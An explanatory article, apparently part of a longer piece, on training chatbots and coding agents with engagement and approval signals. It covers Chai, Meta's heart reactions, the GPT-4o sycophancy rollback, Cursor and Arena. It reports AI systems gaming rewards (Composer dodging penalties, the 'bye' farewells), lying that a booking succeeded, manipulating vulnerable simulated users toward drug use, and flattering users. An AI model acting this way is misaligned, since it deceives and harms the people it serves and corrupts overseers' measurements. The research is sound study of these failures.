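Here r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations of the base policy's rewards. D is the square root of the χ² divergence. Like KL divergence, χ² divergence measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy, but it grows much faster when the system does things the base policy almost never did. If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2, the true gain must be at least 0.6 at D = 2.5. At D = 5, the lower bound is −1.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

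This suggests penalising χ² divergence in training. In the language model, the true score was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the usual KL penalty. But that difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence for changing the standard method.

The insulin results are much clearer. Penalising changes to individual doses did no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses, repeated over time, still led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in both the doses and the resulting glucose levels cut the true penalty from 72,600 to 47,600, close to the 43,400 from training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that developers reward one reply at a time, but they differ for long conversations and for agents that take many steps.

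For each method, the researchers reported the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer usually can't observe. They also found that the large reward model could itself be hacked with enough optimisation.

### Conversation length and retention on Chai

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its developers wanted users to talk for longer and keep coming back. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how they used records of past conversations:

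1. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland.
2. They labelled past replies automatically. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking afterwards, if the user did not press the button for a different reply, or if both were true.
3. They trained a small reward model to predict the label from the recent conversation.
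4. In the app, the chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and users saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

The first label corresponds to watch time. The method is also more like a recommender than like full AI training, because the reward model only selected among the chatbot's replies and did not change the chatbot itself.

In a test lasting 30 days, the team compared three reward models with the same chatbot choosing replies without one.

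| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model aimed at conversation length produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The uncertainty on each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points, so this is reasonably good evidence that conversation length is a poor substitute even for retention, the company's own goal. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar mismatch among users of an earlier chatbot, Zo, where people with the longest sessions ended up having fewer of them. This is only a correlation, and perhaps the people who talked at length were different from those who visited often.

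Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that conversations became up to 70% longer and that this increased retention by over 30%. In their tables, the largest increase in conversation length is 51%, and the version with 30% more retention had conversations only 17% longer. Their text still has a placeholder "X" in place of some results. The 30-day comparison is more useful than the figures in the abstract.

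They report no reward hacking, but choosing among four replies is very weak optimisation. The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of 0.64 for four replies, compared with 5.9 for 1,000. They also did not measure whether people were better off, so any harm to users would have gone unnoticed.

### Training on hearts at Meta

The Meta experiment with heart reactions went further than Chai's, because the team changed the chatbot itself. Han and colleagues worked in five steps:

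1. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly linked to new users coming back.
2. They trained their reward model for hearts on each reply together with the user's latest message and up to ten earlier turns. Shown one reply that got a heart and one that did not, it would score the first higher about 85% of the time.
3. They tested the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that each version had brought.
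4. They trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. For each prompt the model wrote four replies, and training favoured the one with the highest reward. A KL penalty limited drift.
5. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, which differed only in the weight on hearts, and recorded reactions to a million prompts for each.

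| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | none | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Both Meta versions became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

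The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said "bye", and said it again when the user typed more. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this association, and training then led the aggressive version to say "bye" even when there had been no pleasant conversation. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

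Chai's reward favoured replies that kept people talking, so a chatbot that said goodbye early would have scored badly. Hearts and conversation length are both engagement signals, but they push a chatbot in opposite directions, so what a model learns from engagement depends on which reaction the company records.

The correlation of 0.95 gave the team no sign of any of this. It came from ten versions that had not been trained to get hearts, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that such a correlation can break down once training begins. This one did not break down completely, since hearts did increase, but it couldn't show what else the model would do to get them.

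Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their own results contradict this. They report a 16% fall in helpfulness for that version, although percentages mean little for a score whose zero point is arbitrary. The score fell by 0.25 points, which means annotators would prefer a baseline answer about 56% of the time if their choices match the score. The share of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts also rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.7%.

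The true uncertainty is also probably larger than reported, because the team treated every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many. For the moderate version, the calculated range already runs from a 1% gain to a 19% gain.

Lowering the weight on hearts was the most effective remedy. With a moderate weight, the model did not repeat its farewells and lost little helpfulness, but it also lost about two-thirds of the extra hearts. Another problem was that users rarely give hearts to a refusal, even when refusing is right, and filtering the training data helped only marginally with this. The team suggested rewarding hearts only on replies that also score highly for helpfulness, but left this for later work.

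### Manipulating the few users who reward it

Training on heart reactions at Meta produced a mostly harmless trick. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues investigated whether training on users' reactions could lead to something worse. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which its developers had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Over several rounds, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

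In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage that behaviour.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such feedback. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their drug use, while giving everyone else sound advice.

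Training can favour a chatbot that treats vulnerable users differently, even when they are rare. Suppose a vulnerable user gives +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, and everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that always gives sound advice averages 0.96, and one that always encourages people averages −0.96. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards averages 1. That is only 0.04 more than always giving sound advice, but training can still produce this behaviour. A tester who reviewed the chatbot's conversations with 100 random users would see about two harmful ones.

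Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model.

The remedies had mixed results:

- Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the scores on standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
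- Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about success and began talking users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

The users in these experiments were simulated, which is an obvious objection to the results. In the 2% experiment, the descriptions of vulnerable users also implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held when they removed this hint. They argue that experiments with real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful, and that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to give feedback like that of the vulnerable simulated users. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether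 answers were correct.

That is a fair reply about whether such behaviour can arise, but it doesn't show how often it would in a real product. Its users also give feedback on many other subjects, and training on all of it might dilute a rare pattern. Model size doesn't account for the result within the range the researchers tested, because harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are still much smaller than today's leading systems.

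Paid annotators offer some protection because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot talking with a user, however, can adapt to that person.

### Models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete for an audience, much as YouTube creators compete for viewers. Two small models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

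They then compared each trained model with its original version and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or harmful content. These results are for the second method, and a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
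| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but disinformation still increased, most of all in Qwen's social media posts. In one post, the model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the source article said at least 78. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

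The abstract makes the pattern look clearer than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, while the run with the 14% rise had a 5.9-point gain. The election figures also combine different runs. The "increase in sales" is a lead in head-to-head comparisons and involved no actual purchases.

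Some of the changes are also very small. The sales test used 1,024 products, so Llama's rise in misrepresentation means about three more pitches. The rise in Qwen's social media posts with disinformation, from about 17 to 49, is much harder to dismiss. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's checks three times, but this shows only how consistent the checker was, not whether a second training run would give the same result.

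Because the audiences were simulated, the researchers also asked real people to compare product descriptions Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that training also made the descriptions more persuasive to real people. It doesn't show that false claims caused the preference, and real buyers might punish a false claim once the product arrived.

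The researchers repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, described by age, education and income instead of life stories. Exaggerated sales claims and populist campaign language increased again, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common. Competition for approval therefore does not always make a model less honest. The effect depends on what the audience rewards, and perhaps on how misleading the model already was, since Llama's posts contained the most disinformation before training and less afterwards.

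One safeguard took effect when El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's own service, which rejected the job because the material concerned elections. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Why people reward flattery

All these methods rely on people to reward better answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do so when an AI system is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

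They first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models, including GPT-5 and a version of GPT-4o from before the update that users criticised as too flattering. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these posts.

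On more general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "47% higher". It is unclear from the paper whether this means 47 percentage points higher (86%) or 47% higher in relative terms (57%). The comparison also omits replies that took no explicit position, so for a typical model it covers 885 of 3,027 questions.

Two experiments then measured the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read an AI reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

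After the live conversations, people who had used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined conflicts, while the preference for flattery was about the same.

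The participants in Cheng and colleagues' study sincerely preferred flattering responses that may have been bad for them, so training a model on their ratings would favour flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model this way, so they showed that the incentive exists but not how much flattery it would produce.

A more serious weakness is that the other chatbot was instructed to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. People may have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because the alternative was harsh, and a tactful chatbot that raised the other person's point of view might have done better on both measures. The flattering chatbot was realistic, since the researchers checked that it endorsed people's behaviour about as often as commercial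 models do.

Harm from flattery is also harder to show in the live study, because the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts in which nobody knew who had been at fault. They also recorded what people intended to do straight after a single conversation, not whether they later apologised. The imagined conflicts provide a firmer standard, since the forum had judged the writer to be wrong, but the participants had no relationship of their own at stake.

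Asking users to watch out for flattery may not be enough, because participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Cheng and colleagues suggest warnings in the interface, lessons on how AI systems behave, and training that accounts for longer-term benefits, but they tested none of these.

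## What happened in AI products and public model rankings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that praised users' ideas and agreed with them far too readily. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong, which makes this the best-documented case of a released AI system getting worse after training on approval.

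### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to ChatGPT combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish the weight of either signal.

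Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but separate tests can miss a combined effect. In an invented example, the existing rewards score a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.15 to the flattering reply. With any one change, the candid reply still leads by 0.15, but with all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.15 and training starts to favour flattery.

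OpenAI then tested the combined model, which looked good on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding and chat. The safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the new model with users of the existing one, people seemed to like the new model. Expert staff also talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

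OpenAI did not require a sycophancy check before release, although it had instructed its models in its guidelines to avoid sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, and thumbs-up was one of the things the test measured. If users reward flattery, the training reward and the test result rise together. Afrin and Shihab warn about this kind of shared error in panels of judges. The expert testers' impressions were more independent evidence, but OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

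OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

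OpenAI undid the change quickly by restoring a saved version of ChatGPT, but that version was also too sycophantic. According to the New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), OpenAI had released the restored version in late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which was less validating, became the default in August.

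After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for interested users. These are sensible responses to the failure it described, and the commitment on blocking launches matters most because expert testers had doubts in April and the company overruled them.

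### Return visits and the choice of a version

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, described another way in which user behaviour influenced the update. Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and gave some users the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI released the version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users had preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

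So thumbs-up data affected how OpenAI trained the model, while return visits affected which trained model it chose. Choosing models by return visits can favour flattery even if no reward signal includes those visits. It resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the company picks among whole models instead of single answers. OpenAI says it looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests, which is consistent with the employees' description but much vaguer.

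The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results, but the employees' account suggests that the warning was more specific than a vague feeling.

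The Times report also weakens OpenAI's first explanation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But HH also did well on return visits, which look more like long-term satisfaction than a thumbs-up does. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments likewise said they were more likely to return to a flattering chatbot. Users might have tired of HH in a longer test, but OpenAI did not publish the test's length or the size of the difference.

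An OpenAI spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company built ChatGPT to help people "thrive and reach their goals". She said it also watched whether users returned "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That inference is reasonable for someone who returns every day with a spreadsheet problem, but return visits also increase when someone has become dependent on the chatbot.

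OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In a month-long study it had run with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This means a company can't take heavy use as proof that a person is doing well, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the harm, since lonely or troubled people may use it more.

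The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so these cases are not evidence about that one update. They also don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some people among its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway.

A test based on averages can miss harm to a small group. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That is 560,000 people out of 800 million, but only 70 in a test with 100,000 users. If all 70 reacted badly to a new version while everyone else liked it slightly more, the average would still rise. Williams and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations.

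### Coding assistants trained on user reactions

Makers of coding assistants also train on what users do, and some have described the results in detail. They have an advantage over makers of chat assistants, because a programmer soon finds out whether a suggestion works.

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

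0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Without the penalty, the model would increase its reward by making suggestions constantly.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). At a hypothetical old acceptance rate of 25%, 1,000 suggestions from the old model would bring 250 acceptances and 750 interruptions. The new model would make 790 suggestions instead, bringing about 253 acceptances and 537 interruptions. This usage signal seems to have served users, although Cursor did not report whether the accepted code was any better.

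GitHub found that acceptance rate could also be a misleading measure. It had originally optimised its assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. The company also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code, and reports a 20% increase in that measure alongside a 12% higher acceptance rate.

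An early model from GitHub's later training had a different fault: its completions were too long and full of unnecessary comments (explanatory notes in code). GitHub added a penalty for these comments. The company says it was rewarding quality, relevance and helpfulness at this stage, so the case is evidence about designed rewards more than about user acceptance.

The clearest cases of gaming come from Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release.

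At first, the team discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid request to read a file or run a command. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid request on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do so. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success then averages −0.2, so asking a question scores better. The Tab reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who is typing doesn't need a suggestion every time, but someone who asks Composer to change a program usually wants an edit. Jackson and colleagues saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

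They argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also harder to do successfully, because people who need working code are more likely to reject bad output than a simulation is. An A/B test gives this some support. In it, 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the reward had also been encouraging Composer to ask too many questions, and the team caught this by monitoring how often it edited files. Users have even less reason to complain about flattery than programmers have to complain about an assistant that keeps asking questions.

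Changing a reward to correct a fault can also teach a model to hide the fault. For example, if a developer penalises a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them.

### How Arena ranks models by votes

The nearest AI counterpart to Trending is Arena, a public ranking that AI companies want to lead. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026.

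A visitor enters a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models, then votes for the better one or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the strength of each opponent into account. On Arena's scale, leaving ties aside,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

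Under Arena's rating formula, a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning a comparison. Developers use the same formula, apart from the scale, to train reward models from human comparisons. A reward model scores single answers, while Arena scores whole models, but both predict which answer people will prefer.

Arena's design avoids some weaknesses of the Most Viewed list. Voters compare two answers instead of just opening one, and they don't know which model wrote which. According to Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, leading models may appear in more comparisons and so collect more votes, but the site reweights the results to keep this from biasing the scores. By contrast, videos on the Most Viewed list gained views from being listed, which helped keep them there. But Arena still measures what voters prefer, and they may prefer a confident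 or flattering answer to a correct one.

### Private testing and the Llama 4 entry

Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million Arena comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, so they had a competitive interest as well as useful experience. They found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions for the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten.

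Choosing the best score from many versions raises the published score partly through luck, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. That part of the gain fades as new votes arrive. The rest lasts because some versions do please voters more.

Most of the dispute about the size of the gain comes from confusing identical versions with versions that differ in true strength. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that could differ in true strength. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in their detailed account. More versions can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so one figure is probably left over from an earlier simulation. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, describes a simulation of 50 identical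 submissions that found negligible differences. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

The two estimates disagree because they imply different spreads in the scores. The best of 50 scores drawn from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of 20 lies 1.87 standard deviations above it, so a gain of 50 points implies about 27. The smaller spread is reasonable for identical models whose scores differ only by luck. A company testing 20 different designs could see a larger one, but nobody outside Meta or Arena knows how much Meta's 27 versions differed.

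Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that this gap was within the expected error, but a company that could publish only the higher score would benefit from that error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them, though these scores were also uncertain by 20 points or more.

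Private testing also gives companies the prompts that voters send to their models. The researchers estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, the researchers trained models with different proportions of it. A model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a separate test. A model trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but did little better on other tasks. This is fair evidence that developers can train for the kind of prompts Arena users send without improving a model generally.

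Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on Arena's own ranking. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But Laidlaw and colleagues showed that such a correlation can break down once someone optimises for the test, so the objection has some merit.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on a public ranking site. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, people were confused because they didn't find the model better than others ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", not the one it had released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the site as saying that Meta should have made clear that its entry was customized to optimize for human preference. The site published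 more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model and added the public version to the ranking.

Meta's model earned second place with votes from real people, who preferred its answers because Meta had tailored the model to their preferences. Unlike viewers who click on a misleading thumbnail, these voters saw the whole answer before they chose. But anyone who used the ranking to pick a model would have got a different model from the one that was ranked.

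### Arena's reply and its rules in 2026

Arena defended pre-release testing, saying it was "a positive thing" if it helped models optimise for millions of people's preferences, according to The Decoder. The benefit depends on whether those preferences are the goal or a proxy for it. They may be close to the goal in casual conversation, but voters often can't tell which answer is right when judging medical advice or a mathematical proof.

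Arena and the researchers hardly disagree about how much of the ranking's activity came from open models. Arena put the share at 40.9% and said the researchers had claimed 8.8%. But Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those with only downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to all developers. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. An equal right to test helps less if some developers don't know about it or can't afford to build many versions.

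Arena has since changed some of its rules, and its April 2026 policy requires ranked models to be publicly available. A company may show a model on Arena up to two weeks before releasing it elsewhere, but it must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule addresses what Meta did in 2025.

If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now treats the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. It first planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models while listing only 47 as retired.

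Arena did not adopt the researchers' two main recommendations, which were to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Companies can still test many versions and withdraw any of them, much as Greenberg deleted and re-uploaded videos that had not reached the Most Viewed list in time. Collecting new votes on the winning version removes the luck from its score, but that version was still selected for pleasing voters.

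Small advantages matter because the leading models are so close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first at the start of September with 1,507 points, two more than the next model. All of the top ten scored above 1,492. By the formula, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, so voters would barely notice the difference between first and tenth. Arena's estimate for the effect of luck, 11 points, would cover most of that gap until new votes removed the effect. The score of the eighth-place model, from Google, was still marked preliminary.

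Arena also runs a paid evaluation service, which had annualised revenue of $100 million according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put the company's value at $3.1 billion in October 2026, nearly twice its value in January. Arena's customers include AI developers, so it earns money from companies it ranks. This is a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't show that Arena favours its customers. Arena has published its ranking software and some of its data, which makes such checks easier than they were for Trending.

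Arena introduced an alignment ranking along with the October funding. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that the ranking checks whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena now measures some faults separately from its preference ranking, and developers will have a reason to optimise for the new ranking too.

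### What developers say about engagement

In August 2025 OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It also said it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI therefore rejected watch time as a measure of success but not return visits, the measure that had favoured HH.

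Anthropic went further in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which says that Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. In contrast, Nie and colleagues at Meta openly made engagement their goal for chatbot characters, as Chai's developers had done in 2023. Engagement is a more natural aim for an entertainment character than for a general assistant because the character has no correct answer to give, but people can still regret the hours they spend with it.

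Evidence about practice is much more limited than these statements, and most of it concerns OpenAI. Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would make ChatGPT friendlier for people who wanted that.

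The memo is consistent with the August statement, because a company can gain daily users by attracting new people or by being more useful, without making anyone's conversations longer. A company-wide target also doesn't show what OpenAI rewards in training, just as YouTube's goal of a billion hours a day didn't show what was in its ranking formula. But the target gives staff a reason to prefer whichever version brings people back, and the April update had shown that this preference can lead to a sycophantic model.

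There is no comparable public report on how return visits affect the way Anthropic, Google and Meta choose between versions. These companies may handle this better, or fewer of their employees may have talked to journalists. Outsiders can test a released chatbot for flattery, as Cheng and colleagues did with 11 models, but they can't see how the developer weighted its reward signals, which versions it rejected, or how large a rise in return visits would lead it to overrule its own testers.
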